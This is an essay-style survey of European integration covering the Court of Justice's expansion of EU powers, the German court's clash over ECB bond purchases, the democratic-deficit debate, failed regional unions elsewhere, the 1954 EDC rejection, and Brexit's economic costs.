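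The Court widened the Community's powers too. In 1971 it ruled that where the Community could make internal rules on a subject, it could also sign treaties on that subject with other countries. The Court later applied market rules to health care, a field governments had tried to keep for themselves. In 1998, for example, it ruled that a Luxembourg insurer could not make Raymond Kohll get permission before his daughter saw an orthodontist in Germany. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet conclude that the Court virtually created the Union's authority over health care, despite consistent opposition from governments.

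A clause for building the single market posed a greater risk to individual governments, because it required only a weighted majority. In 1998 the members used it to ban nearly all tobacco advertising, even though the treaty ruled out harmonising national laws to protect health. Germany voted against the ban, lost and went to court. In October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the law. It said that the clause gave no general power to regulate the market, and that a law based on it had to remove real obstacles to trade or real distortions of competition, which a ban on advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols did not do.

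The *Tobacco Advertising* judgment showed that the Court would enforce a limit, but the limit was fairly loose. In 2003 the members passed a narrower ban that covered newspapers, radio and the internet, where advertisements do cross borders. Germany sued again and lost in 2006.

### Who decides where delegated power ends?

In both tobacco cases, a European court decided how far European powers went. Weiler had seen the difficulty in this long before. The treaty let the Court of Justice annul measures for "lack of competence", and the Court took this to give it the final say on the limits of European powers. But how much power a country has handed over is arguably also a question about that country's constitution, which its own courts interpret.

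Germany's Constitutional Court took that view, and the two courts disagreed about the European Central Bank's bond purchases. In March 2015 the bank began buying large amounts of government bonds to raise inflation from close to zero towards its target of just under 2 per cent. By late 2019 it and the national central banks held about €2.1 trillion of public sector bonds under the programme. Several groups of Germans complained that this went beyond monetary policy, the only policy the treaty had assigned to the bank. The German judges asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, and in December 2018 it upheld the purchases.

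On 5 May 2020 the German court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It said the Central Bank had not shown that it had weighed the benefits of the purchases against their effects on savers, house prices and weak companies. It called the Court of Justice's review of this point incomprehensible, and held that both institutions had exceeded their powers. Unless the Central Bank produced a proper assessment within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases. Three days later the Court of Justice replied in a press release that it alone could rule that a European institution had broken European law.

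The parties settled the practical dispute without deciding who was right. In June the Central Bank's governing council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases and let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. The parliament said in July that it was satisfied, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases. In 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its judgment further. The Commission began legal action against Germany that June but dropped it in December, after the German government affirmed that European law came first and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. The government could not guarantee that, because it cannot give orders to its Constitutional Court.

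The Central Bank stopped adding to its holdings of these bonds in 2022 and stopped replacing maturing ones in 2023, so the original case now has little practical importance. Neither court has withdrawn its claim to the final say. In December 2022 the German court dismissed a challenge to the Union's pandemic recovery fund, but it did examine whether the Union had exceeded its powers. The episode suggests that a national court can make even a very independent institution explain itself. But the case did not stop the purchases, and a court in a small country might not have obtained even an explanation.

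### Lost control or deliberate self-binding

Moravcsik argues that governments gave up control on purpose, to make their promises credible. Suppose two countries each gain 5 from open trade. Either can gain another 2 by secretly favouring its own firms, but the other then loses 4. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 3. If a court fines every cheat 3, cheating leaves a country worse off, so both keep their promises and get 5. But this works only if neither government can stop the court from fining it when it loses a case.

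On this view, governments accept an unwelcome ruling as part of the arrangement. Pierson complains that such accounts are hard to refute, because after the event one can nearly always find government preferences that fit the result. A government's protests in court are weak evidence of what it wanted, because even a government that wanted strict judges would defend itself when sued. The three governments that argued against Van Gend en Loos may have been surprised by direct effect, or may just have been trying to win the case.

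Records from before the delegation are better evidence. Governments openly debated the Central Bank's independence and wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty, which looks like deliberate self-binding, although few of them can have imagined bond purchases on the scale of 2015. They expected nothing to come of the equal pay article, so the later rulings look like lost control. Governments had also promised one another not to raise customs duties, so a ruling that held them to that promise is weaker evidence of lost control than one that made them pay for orthodontic treatment abroad, which they had not promised to do.

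Another test is what governments did the next time they had a free choice. At Maastricht they kept the Court out of foreign policy and most police cooperation, which suggests it had gone further than they wanted. Yet the same treaty let the Court fine governments that ignored its judgments, which makes sense only if they wanted it to be effective. Every country that joined from 1973 onwards also knew that European law would override its own and accepted this as a condition of entry.

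A doctrine could have survived because governments accepted it or because one of them vetoed its reversal. The clearest sign of lost control would be an attempt to reverse it that most governments supported and one or two blocked. If no government tried, even when a ruling harmed their interests and reversing it would not have endangered the single market, consent would be the better explanation.

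Moravcsik treats the Court as an exception and warns against generalising from it. It had independent national courts with reasons to cooperate, many litigants with money at stake, and time to act before governments responded. He says scholars keep citing the same few examples of the Commission escaping government control, such as telecommunications and some environmental laws, and neglect its failures. He also disputes Pierson's claim that governments' preferences shift, arguing that Britain, France and Germany each wanted much the same things from trade and farm policy for four decades. He is probably right that most decisions went roughly as governments intended. But the Court's doctrines apply to every field of European law, so even a rare loss of control over it had very wide effects.

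Both explanations can be true of the same decision. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians often design agencies that they cannot control themselves, because that is the only way to keep the agencies out of their opponents' hands. Ministers who do this bind themselves deliberately, but they mainly bind later governments, which had no say.

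## Is the European Union a case of concentrated, unaccountable power?

Governments lost control of some European decisions, but that alone doesn't make the European Union powerful. It is very weak by some measures and very strong by others, so whether we call it powerful depends partly on which measures we use.

### How much power the Union has

The Council of the EU puts the agreed budget for 2026 at €192.8 billion, or 1.00 per cent of the members' combined national income. In 2005, before the Union took on some of its present work, Moravcsik compared its staff and share of public spending with those of the American federal government.

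| | European Union | United States federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1 per cent of national income (2026) | More than a fifth of national output |
| Share of all public spending | About 2 per cent (2005) | About 70 per cent (2005) |
| Civilian staff | Under 30,000 (2005) | About forty times as many (2005) |
| Taxation | Customs duties, but no income tax | Income tax and many others |
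| Borrowing | Large sums for particular purposes | General borrowing within limits set by Congress |
| Force | Border guards, but no army or general police | Armed forces, federal police and prisons |

Two-thirds of the EU's budget goes to two headings, one mainly for regional development and the other mainly for farming. Apart from customs duties, most of its revenue comes from national governments. The European Commission (2026) lists payments based on each country's national income, value added tax and unrecycled plastic packaging.

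Borrowing has changed most since 2005. The legal scholar de Witte (2025), in *Rule in the New European Union*, puts the pandemic package that included the recovery fund at €750 billion, nearly four times the 2026 budget. The Commission raises this money by selling debt to investors. *Questions and answers on the agreement on the 2026 EU annual budget* states that the EU budget also backs the €150 billion in defence loans, which remain available until the end of 2030.

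Parliament has less say over this borrowing than over the budget. It approved the 2026 budget by 419 votes to 185, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts EU budget for 2026* (2025). But it had no vote on the defence loans, which the Council adopted under an emergency clause. Parliament took the Council to court over this in 2025.

The Union's means of coercion are growing from a very low base. De Witte reports that the border agency Frontex had 500 staff in 2017 and should have 10,000 in 2027, though most would be officers on loan from national forces.

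In a few fields, however, the centre is about as strong as a federal government. No member can set its own tariffs, and the Commission negotiates trade agreements for all of them. The European Central Bank sets monetary policy for the euro area, and European rules on the single market override national ones. In competition policy, the Commission can act against the wishes of the largest members, as it did in 2019 when it blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the German and French governments both wanted.

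The EU budget is a poor measure of this kind of power. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone points out in *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014) that those who must obey a regulation bear its costs. If the Union requires 5,000 factories to install filters at €1 million each, the rule costs €5 billion, but almost none of that appears in the budget. Moravcsik's figures are therefore good evidence that the Union is not a superstate with its own army and welfare system, but weak evidence that it has little effect on its members.

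### Integration by stealth

Majone defended the Union in the 1990s, when he thought that European regulators with narrow tasks could rely on the democratic backing of the national governments that appointed them. He became more critical as the tasks multiplied, and he objected to how the Union had acquired them. He calls the method "integration by stealth", meaning the pursuit of political integration under the guise of economic integration.

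In an earlier paper, *The 'Referendum Threat', the Rationally Ignorant Voter, and the Political Culture*, Majone (2009) described a strategy of presenting the public with accomplished facts, so that opposition and debate became useless. His main example is the euro, which governments adopted before agreeing on a political union or close coordination of their budgets.

Suppose a voter would have rejected today's Union if anyone had offered it all at once. The offer in 1957 was a common market, in 1992 a currency, and in 2012 a bank supervisor to help save the currency. This voter could never compare the complete Union with life outside it.

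Elections to the European Parliament don't provide that choice, because parties fight them mostly on national issues. Majone stresses that turnout fell from 63 per cent in 1979 to 45.7 per cent in 2004, even as the Parliament gained powers. Turnout recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024, but higher turnout doesn't mean that the elections are about European issues.

The word "stealth" exaggerates the secrecy, because Schuman declared the aim openly and national parliaments, and in some countries voters, approved the treaties. But people can know the general direction without being told honestly about the drawbacks. Majone quotes Pascal Lamy, a former aide to Delors, who said that Monnet's approach was to carry on "without telling them too much about what was happening".

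*The European Union's Democratic and Other Deficits* (Majone, 2010) also gives a reason why accountability tends to weaken as a body takes on more tasks. The Parliament can hardly punish the Commission for one failure without disrupting everything else it does. Suppose the Commission does nine jobs well and one badly. The Parliament can dismiss all the commissioners or none, so it will probably put up with the bad job. Dismissal also requires two-thirds of the votes cast. When Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 to avoid such a vote, the charges concerned incompetence and corruption, not policy.

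This argument matters for step-by-step integration because each task added to the Commission makes it more disruptive for Parliament to dismiss the whole body, even if nobody seizes new powers or breaks a rule. The problem would be smaller if Parliament could dismiss individual commissioners.

Majone thinks that the Union may eventually become a "club of clubs", with different groups of countries cooperating on different subjects, and he cites Mitrany as an early advocate of this kind of integration. But separate clubs would not necessarily be accountable. Theiler (2022) points out in *International functionalism and democracy* that Mitrany made no provision for democracy inside his proposed agencies. Mitrany believed in "technical self-determination", meaning that experts could identify people's needs and decide how to meet them without serious dispute.

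Theiler considers the belief in uncontested expertise naive. An authority that manages a river may have to choose between protecting a town from floods and storing water for farmers, and no engineer can calculate whose interests should come first. But Theiler thinks Mitrany's scheme can work without that belief. An agency could have democratic institutions of its own, and people who share a need might accept its decisions even if they don't feel they belong to one nation.

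### Is there a democratic deficit?

The case for the defence comes from Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*. He compares the Union with existing democracies rather than with an ideal one, and his argument has five main premises:

1. The Union's powers are narrow.
2. It can pass laws only with very broad agreement.
3. Voters control it through their national governments and the European Parliament.
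4. Its most independent officials do work that democracies usually keep away from elections.
5. Voters care little about most of the subjects it handles, so more elections would not produce much more participation.

The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006). They accept part of this argument, including that EU policies may be fairly close to what the median European voter wants. But they object that good results today do not show that the institutions will keep producing them. A kind king may govern well, but his subjects have no reliable way to correct him or to choose a kind successor.

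Moravcsik argued that the EU's powers were narrow, since none of the five issues that mattered most to western European voters (health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation) was mainly the Union's responsibility. This was a strong point in 2002, but the euro crisis later gave European institutions influence over several of these issues.

The need for broad agreement makes it hard to pass a law that harms a large group. When Moravcsik wrote, most laws needed at least 74 per cent of the governments' weighted votes. Since 2014, 55 per cent of the governments have been enough if they represent 65 per cent of the population, so the protection is somewhat weaker. Follesdal and Hix also note that vetoes can help a small, well-organised group block a popular change, as the gun lobby has done in the United States.

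Vetoes are even less useful against rules that already exist. In most fields only the Commission can propose a law or the repeal of one. Majone compares this with ancient Sparta, where the assembly could vote on the elders' proposals but not make its own. A majority of Europe's governments and parliamentarians could therefore be stuck with a policy they dislike, like the three voters who could not propose a return to x. They can, however, ask the Commission for a proposal, and a refusal would be politically awkward.

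Voters have real control through their national governments, because ministers in the Council act under instructions from governments that voters can remove. But Follesdal and Hix argue that national parliaments find it much harder to supervise ministers in Brussels than at home. A government can also be outvoted, and its voters are then bound by a law that their own representative opposed. The European Parliament offers them some protection in that case, since most laws also need its consent.

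Moravcsik is right that democracies often insulate judges, central bankers and competition authorities from elections. He has since conceded that the European Central Bank is more independent than any national central bank and might need a political counterweight. Majone had similarly argued that regulators should be insulated because good regulation benefits everyone. Follesdal and Hix answer that most EU policies create losers. A common market harms companies that had relied on protection, and a pollution rule costs factory owners money, so somebody has to choose between interests.

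Follesdal and Hix's best argument is that voters lack interest partly because there is no real contest. Moravcsik treats that lack of interest as a reason not to hold more European elections. People usually learn what is at stake in a policy when rival parties argue about it. Few voters have a view on whether European law should make it easier for small firms to dismiss workers. If two candidates for Commission president disagreed about that, many more would soon form one.

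Without such a contest, the Union also lacks what Follesdal and Hix call an opposition. British voters who dislike their government's policies can vote for another party without wanting to abolish Parliament, but voters who dislike EU policies have no alternative European government to support and may turn against the Union itself.

Since 2006, voters have gained some influence over who becomes Commission president, but governments can still ignore it. In 2014 the main European party groups named candidates for the post, and governments nominated Jean-Claude Juncker, whose group had won the most seats. In 2019 they chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate. She was a candidate in 2024 and won a second term. The campaigns have produced little contest over policy.

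### The euro crisis lending programmes

Ireland's experience in the euro crisis is a good test of both positions. At the end of 2010, the Irish government could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, so it took loans from European funds and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In return, it accepted a memorandum that set out spending cuts, tax rises and other reforms. Officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, known as the troika, checked its progress every quarter.

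Majone says that these memoranda reached ever further into the details of national legislation, and he quotes Scharpf's description of the borrowers as in a form of "receivership", like a bankrupt company. In 2011, according to Majone, the German parliament's finance committee discussed a 40-page document on Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament had seen it. German constitutional law required the government to keep its parliament informed about the money it was risking, so the German parliament's right to hold its government to account came at the expense of the Irish parliament's.

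Moravcsik's defence is weak in this case. The programmes covered taxes and social spending, which were supposed to be national matters. The Irish government could refuse the conditions only by giving up loans it badly needed, so its veto gave it little power. German voters, whose representatives were lending the money, had much more indirect control than Irish voters.

The Irish case is also a problem for Follesdal and Hix's argument. Ireland had a real contest over leaders in February 2011, and voters threw out the government that had agreed to the programme, but the new government kept to most of it. Greek voters had a similar experience in 2015. A Europe-wide election would have been more democratic and given someone a mandate to decide who should pay, but it would not necessarily have given Irish voters more control. Ireland has only about 1 per cent of the Union's population, and voters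 in the lending countries would have greatly outnumbered those in the borrowing ones.

Any lender would have set conditions, and Ireland left its programme at the end of 2013, so the loss of self-government was not permanent. But some controls outlasted the loans. Under the rules Majone describes, euro governments send their draft budgets by 15 October to the Commission, which gives an opinion by 30 November. National parliaments then have a month to pass the budget. Majone feared that such rules would turn the democratic deficit into a "democratic default", with national parliaments reduced to carrying out decisions made elsewhere.

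That has not happened, partly because governments are reluctant to punish one another. In 2016, finance ministers set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero after both countries broke the deficit limit. The Commission can criticise a budget, but a government that doesn't need emergency loans is still largely free to ignore it. The euro crisis therefore shows how much control a member can lose when its fallback collapses, but the Union does not normally govern that way.

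### Is the Union becoming able to rule directly?

De Witte thinks power is shifting permanently towards the Union's central institutions. The Union has traditionally governed through its members, which collect the taxes, employ the inspectors and run the courts. He argues that three developments that strengthen one another are now giving it the means to govern people and companies more directly.

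The EU has built central infrastructure, including Frontex, the system for supervising banks and new health agencies. It has also centralised money and decisions. Under the pandemic package, for instance, the Commission both borrowed the funds and negotiated the conditions for paying them out, so it could steer national spending towards green and digital projects. Finally, European leaders now justify central power differently, talking less about the benefits of a common market and more about European values, a European way of life and the need for Europe to defend its interests.

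De Witte explains why this worries him using the sociologist Charles Tilly's distinction between three ways a government can get people to comply: coercion, payment and winning their commitment. He sees the EU becoming better at the first two but not at winning commitment, because trade unions, churches and other groups that people trust still deal mainly with national governments. Farmers, for example, receive large sums from the EU but remain among its fiercest critics. He concludes that the EU is heading towards a form of rule that is "neither democratic nor stable".

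He also calls direct rule "incomplete and contested", and several facts suggest it is still a long way off. National governments had considerable control over how they spent the pandemic money. The defence loans will pay for weapons that belong to national armies. Member states keep reintroducing checks at their internal borders, and the Commission mostly allows this.

De Witte says it matters less whether governments or EU officials make the decisions than that the decisions are made at the European level. But the difference is important for accountability, because much of the new power lies with the European Council, where the heads of government meet, and voters in each country can replace one of its members.

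If de Witte is right, joint borrowing should become routine, Frontex should rely less on national officers, and the Commission should spend more money without going through national governments. If he is wrong, the member states will repay the pandemic debt without starting anything similar, and the EU budget will stay close to its present size. In 2025 the Commission proposed raising the budget to about 1.26 per cent of national income from 2028, which every government must approve. The budget would still be tiny by federal standards, so control over how national governments spend their own money would be a better sign of direct rule than its size.

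### Power in one place and power in many

People who call the Union unaccountable often have two problems in mind. One is that the Central Bank has concentrated power and is very hard to overrule, although everyone knows it sets interest rates. The other is that in much of the rest of the Union, so many bodies take part in a decision that it is difficult to say who made it.

The approval of medicines is an example. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug and give an opinion, but the Commission makes the formal decision after consulting a committee of national representatives. If the drug proves dangerous, the agency can say that it only gave advice, and the Commission can say that it followed the experts. Majone concludes that sharing responsibility this way reduces accountability "to vanishing point". That is too strong, since people can still challenge the decision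 in court, but the public will find it hard to know whom to blame.

The two problems call for nearly opposite remedies. A central bank needs a counterweight, such as a parliament that can change its mandate. Majone would let the medicines agency make decisions itself and answer for them, as American regulators do under laws that require them to give reasons and publish information. That would concentrate power a little more but probably make it more accountable.

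The lending programmes combined the two problems. In Ireland, power looked concentrated because the lenders could together withhold money the country needed. But an Irish citizen who objected to a pension cut would have found no single body responsible for it. The Irish government could blame the troika, whose three members answered to different people, and the troika could point to the finance ministers who had approved the loans.

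The European Union therefore fits the worry about step-by-step integration only in part. Its authority grew by steps, and its central institutions now hold much of the authority over money, trade and competition. But the Union lacks a federal government's general power over its members, and most of its decisions still need the support of elected governments. Its more common failing is that voters cannot tell who is responsible for a policy and cannot choose a different policy at a European election.

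## What has stopped or reversed integration, in Europe and elsewhere?

Haas and Lindberg drew their theory from western Europe, where integration has gone further than anywhere else, and this makes step-by-step growth look more likely than it is. Suppose 64 groups of countries each adopt a joint policy, and every policy has an even chance of leading to another. On average, only one group will take at least six further steps. A historian who studied only that group would see each step lead to the next and might think the process inevitable. To find out how often integration gets that far, we also have to look at the other 63 groups.

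### How often do international bodies expand?

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) records how many of 25 policy fields each of the 76 organisations in the earlier study of delegation and pooling covered each year from 1950 to 2010. The sample includes organisations that later collapsed, such as Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. But it leaves out plans that never produced a permanent organisation, so it probably still overstates how often integration succeeds.

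Hooghe and colleagues used the wording of founding documents to distinguish general-purpose organisations from task-specific ones. General-purpose organisations have open-ended aims, such as the "ever closer union" of the European treaties, while task-specific ones are set up to deal with a particular problem, such as whale hunting or shipping on the Rhine.

| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
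| Organisations in the sample | 32 | 44 |
| Median number of members | 10 | 110 |
| Policy fields added between founding and 2010, on average | 6.2 | About 1 |
| New members per year, on average | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Rule for admitting a new member | Unanimity in 28 of the 32 | A majority is enough in 31 of the 44 |

At the average annual rates, a general-purpose organisation takes on a new field about every five years, and a task-specific one about every 45 years. More than half the organisations were task-specific, so joint management of one task usually did not spread to others.

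Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between size and community. Governments will sign an open-ended agreement only with countries they expect to interpret it as they do. They measured community by how similar the members were in religion, culture, location, political regime and legal tradition, and found a correlation of −0.85 between this index and the number of members. Organisations with more members therefore tend to have narrower remits. The United Nations covers many subjects and nearly every country, but it can bind its members on very few of those subjects.

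An open-ended agreement does not necessarily cause the growth that follows. Governments that expect to cooperate on more subjects have a reason to write one, and Hooghe and colleagues accept that founders choose the wording with its consequences in mind. Anyone who fears accidental centralisation can take some reassurance from this, since most of the organisations that grew had founders who left room for growth. But a member can't tell from the phrase "ever closer union" which powers it will have to share in thirty years. According to a follow-up study, *Discovering Cooperation*, an open-ended agreement can also lead members to delegate more authority over time, though this depends on their political regimes.

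An organization may also cover a wide range of subjects mostly on paper. The founders of the Arab Maghreb Union, which links five North African states, wanted "comprehensive integration", but its heads of state stopped holding summits after 1994. The period studied was also unusual. Hooghe and colleagues point out that they have in effect studied "a single case", the order that followed the Second World War, when the United States was dominant and there was no world war.

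The postal and telecommunications unions have a much longer record. Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 and the postal union in 1874, and both still do much the same job. The telegraph union took on telephones, radio frequencies and satellite orbits, but all of these concern communication. An agreement on who pays to deliver a letter from Peru to Japan creates few problems that call for joint policy on anything else. Governments have set up separate organisations for other subjects that the mail affects, such as customs and air safety.

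Members have also resisted attempts to widen these unions' work. In 2012 Russia, China and several other countries wanted the telecommunications union to have a larger role in governing the internet. The United States and most European countries objected, and 55 countries declined to sign the resulting treaty, while 89 signed.

In 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the postal union. The union's rates made it cheaper to send some small parcels to an American address from China than from another American city. In September 2019 the members agreed to let countries that receive a lot of mail set their own rates, and the United States stayed. It could have left without losing much, which put it in a strong position to demand a change in the rules.

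### Two economic unions that broke down

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda began with closer practical ties than the six founders of the European Community. Under British rule they had shared a railway, harbours, a postal service, an airline and a currency. They replaced the shared currency with national ones in the mid-1960s. They kept the other services when they founded the East African Community in 1967, but the Community collapsed ten years later.

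The members of the East African Community quarrelled over who benefited, since Kenya had most of the industry and sold its goods to the other two. Tanzania was also building a socialist economy while Kenya encouraged private business. Then Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him. The Community's highest authority consisted of the three presidents, so it could no longer settle disputes. In early 1977 the joint airline broke up over unpaid debts, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. The three governments took until 1984 to agree on how to divide the Community's assets.

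Four countries agreed to form the Central American Common Market in 1960, and Costa Rica joined soon afterwards. Trade among the five grew several times over within a decade, but much of the new industry went to Guatemala and El Salvador, and Honduras complained that it was paying more for its neighbours' manufactured goods than it had paid for imports from elsewhere. Hundreds of thousands of Salvadorans had settled in Honduras, which began to expel many of them in 1969. The two countries fought a four-day war that July. Honduras resumed charging duties on its neighbours' goods at the end of 1970, and its border with El Salvador stayed closed to trade for about a decade.

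Neofunctionalists can answer that Haas expected spillover only among industrial democracies, and most of these countries were neither industrial nor democratic. But they then give up their early claim to a general theory of integration, as Niemann and Schmitter acknowledge. Both cases show that trade and shared services are not enough to hold a union together when members think the gains are unfairly divided and their leaders are enemies.

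Both regions resumed integration after these breakdowns. Central American governments set up a new regional organisation in 1991, and the three East African countries signed a new treaty in 1999.

### The European army and the empty chair

Europe had its own failures, including one before Haas published his book. In October 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. By the summer of 1954 four of them had ratified it, and Italy was waiting for France to act.

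On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the EDC treaty by 319 votes to 264. CVCE's *Debates in the National Assembly on 30 August 1954* explains that the vote was on a procedural motion, which allowed the Assembly to reject the treaty without debating it. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* describes how Communists and Charles de Gaulle's supporters, though political opposites, both fought the treaty as a surrender of sovereignty. Socialists and other parties were split. Many French people also hated the idea of German soldiers in uniform less than ten years after the occupation.

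The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the vote. The threat that had prompted the plan seemed to have faded, since Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended. The 1951 elections had weakened the parties that favoured European integration. West Germany had also negotiated away terms that discriminated against it, which made the treaty less attractive to French deputies than Pleven's plan.

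The Assembly could stop the European army because the treaty needed its consent, but it could not prevent German rearmament. Germany soon formed its own army as a member of NATO, and Mourlon-Druol points out that it gained much more this way than it would have under the rejected treaty. French deputies who had voted no to prevent German rearmament therefore got an outcome they probably liked even less than the treaty.

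In 1965 the opposition came from a government. On 31 March the European Commission, under its president Walter Hallstein, made three linked proposals. France would get secure funding for the common farm policy, which benefited its farmers. In return, the Community would get its own revenue instead of contributions from governments, and the European Parliament would gain more say over the budget. Haas had expected a skilful central body to put together packages like this.

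De Gaulle, by then president, wanted the farm money but not the rest. When the talks failed at the end of June, he withdrew French ministers from Council meetings for seven months. According to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, he wanted a "Europe of the Fatherlands", in which national governments kept control. He also had in mind that majority voting was due to replace unanimity on many subjects in January 1966.

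The boycott was risky for France too. French farmers depended on the Community, and many turned against de Gaulle, who needed a second round to win the presidential election that December. In January 1966 the French government returned and declared that the Council should not outvote a member on a matter of very important national interest. The other five did not agree, and the treaty was not changed, but for nearly two decades ministers acted as if each government had a veto on such matters.

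The historian Luuk van Middelaar, in *Spanning the River*, judges that Hallstein overestimated his strength and that neither side won the crisis. The Commission's tactic backfired because de Gaulle could see what the package was meant to achieve. But the proposals were only delayed. In 1970, a year after de Gaulle left office, the six governments gave the Community its own revenue and the Parliament some powers over the budget. Niemann and Schmitter also observe that the Community still gained tasks and authority in the longer run despite such confrontations.

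### When voters are asked

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that people's views about where power should lie depend on efficiency, on who gains and loses, and on identity. When companies, officials and interest groups make the decisions, the first two dominate. Identity also matters in elections and referendums, because many voters care about who rules them even if a common policy would make them richer. They say the "permissive consensus" of the early decades has become a "constraining dissensus", in which governments must worry about defeat.

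Integration also makes this opposition more likely, because a central body's opponents have more reason to campaign against it as it gains authority. A common steel policy affects few voters directly, but rules on migration or national budgets affect many. Hooghe and colleagues argue that nationalist parties can then make governments refuse to give the body more power, even under strong functional pressure.

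The votes of 2005 fit this theory well. European governments had signed a constitutional treaty that would have replaced the existing treaties with a single text and given official status to a flag and an anthem. French voters rejected it by about 55 per cent in May, and Dutch voters by about 62 per cent three days later. The governments abandoned it, but in 2007 they signed the Treaty of Lisbon, which kept most of the institutional changes and dropped the name, the flag and the anthem. The French and Dutch parliaments approved the new treaty without another referendum. Irish voters rejected it in 2008, then accepted it in 2009 after their government obtained guarantees.

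The referendums therefore changed the form of the treaty more than its substance. Hodson and Puetter (2019) see a wider problem for postfunctionalism, because integration intensified after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, when, according to the theory, public opposition should have held it back. In their view, mainstream governing parties found ways around the opposition. For example, euro governments set up the banking union during an emergency, and no country held a referendum on it.

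The defence community also counts against the idea that mass opposition came late. The philosopher Raymond Aron, whom Mourlon-Druol cites, thought the quarrel over it was France's greatest ideological debate since the Dreyfus affair, the scandal over a Jewish officer's wrongful conviction that divided the country around 1900. The subject may matter more than the date, since armies aroused strong feelings about nationhood in 1954 and coal prices did not. Some technical subjects still attract little attention.

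Voters have sometimes slowed integration for their own country without stopping the others. After Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, the other governments let Denmark stay out of the common currency and joint defence, among other things, and Danes approved the treaty the following year. Britain had already negotiated the right to keep the pound. Such opt-outs weaken the pressure on a reluctant member to integrate, but they also make it easier for the others to go ahead, since they no longer have to satisfy that member.

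An opt-out preserves a legal freedom that a country may seldom use. Denmark keeps the krone at a nearly fixed rate against the euro, so its central bank usually follows the European Central Bank's interest rates, although Denmark has no vote on them. Denmark could still end this policy on its own, which no euro member can do. Opt-outs can also be temporary. In June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Danes voted by two to one to give up their defence opt-out.

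### What it costs to leave

Britain is the only member state to have left the European Union. In June 2016, 52 per cent of voters chose to leave. Britain's membership ended in January 2020, and it left the single market and customs union at the end of that year. The EU treaty set out a procedure for leaving, and the EU had no legal power to prevent it. Membership is therefore reversible, unlike a state's membership of the United States.

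*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation NBER, estimates that by the end of 2025 Britain's output was 6 to 8 per cent lower than it would have been inside the EU, and investment 12 to 13 per cent lower. The estimates draw on national economic data and a survey of British companies. Economists' forecasts from around the time of the referendum were fairly accurate for the first few years but underestimated the loss over the full decade.

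Britain's official forecaster expects Brexit to reduce long-run productivity by about 4 per cent. The Resolution Foundation's *Brejoin would bring back uncertainty, but less than the first time around* (2026) puts the loss of output so far at between 4 and 10 per cent. The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, thinks the estimate of 6 to 8 per cent is far too high, though he accepts that there have been some negative effects. The exact loss is uncertain because nobody can observe a Britain that stayed in the EU, and the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine make the comparison harder. A loss of several per cent still seems likely.

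Lower trade helps to explain the loss. Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, estimate that exports to the EU are about 12 per cent lower than they would have been without Brexit, and imports about 16 per cent lower. They attribute most of this to leaving the single market rather than the customs union, because British companies lost automatic recognition that their products met European rules. An exporter who pays no duty may still need an inspection, a certificate and a vet's signature.

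Leaving the EU cost Britain more because companies spent years not knowing what rules they would face, so they postponed new factories and equipment. The Resolution Foundation cites an estimate that this uncertainty explained most of a 12 per cent shortfall in business investment by 2023–24. A country that settled the terms of its exit quickly might therefore lose less.

These estimates compare leaving with staying, so they measure lock-in rather than the total effect of membership. They don't show whether Britain would have been richer if it had never joined in 1973. In the customs example, they compare 95 with 97 and leave out the original 100. They also exclude the value of self-government, and a voter may reasonably think that making more laws at home is worth some lost income.

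Britain's opt-outs probably made its exit possible. Britain had its own currency, so it avoided the sort of collapse that UBS predicted for a country leaving the euro. A euro member that held the same referendum would have faced a much more frightening choice.

Britain is now rebuilding some of the ties. The Associated Press' *UK and EU strike deals on trade and travel* (2026) reports that at a summit in November 2026 the two sides confirmed agreements to end border checks on plant and animal products, link their carbon markets and let 100,000 young adults from each side live and work on the other. The British government expects the package to add about 0.5 per cent to output, a small part of most estimates of the output lost by leaving. In return, Britain must accept some EU rules that it no longer has a vote on. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not ruled out rejoining, but all 27 members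 would have to agree, whereas Britain could leave without their consent.

### Can economic steps produce a political union?

Supporters of gradual integration have often pointed to Germany, where a customs union came before a national state. In 1834, Prussia and a group of smaller German states abolished most tariffs between them and shared the revenue from a common external tariff. Austria stayed out. In 1871, nearly all the members joined the German Empire under the Prussian king.

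The war of 1866 makes the German customs union a poor example of spillover. When Prussia fought Austria for leadership in Germany, Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover, Württemberg, Baden and several other members of the union sided with Austria, even though they had shared a market with Prussia for up to 32 years. The economic arrangement was stable enough that officials went on collecting the joint customs duties during the fighting, but it had not created political loyalty.

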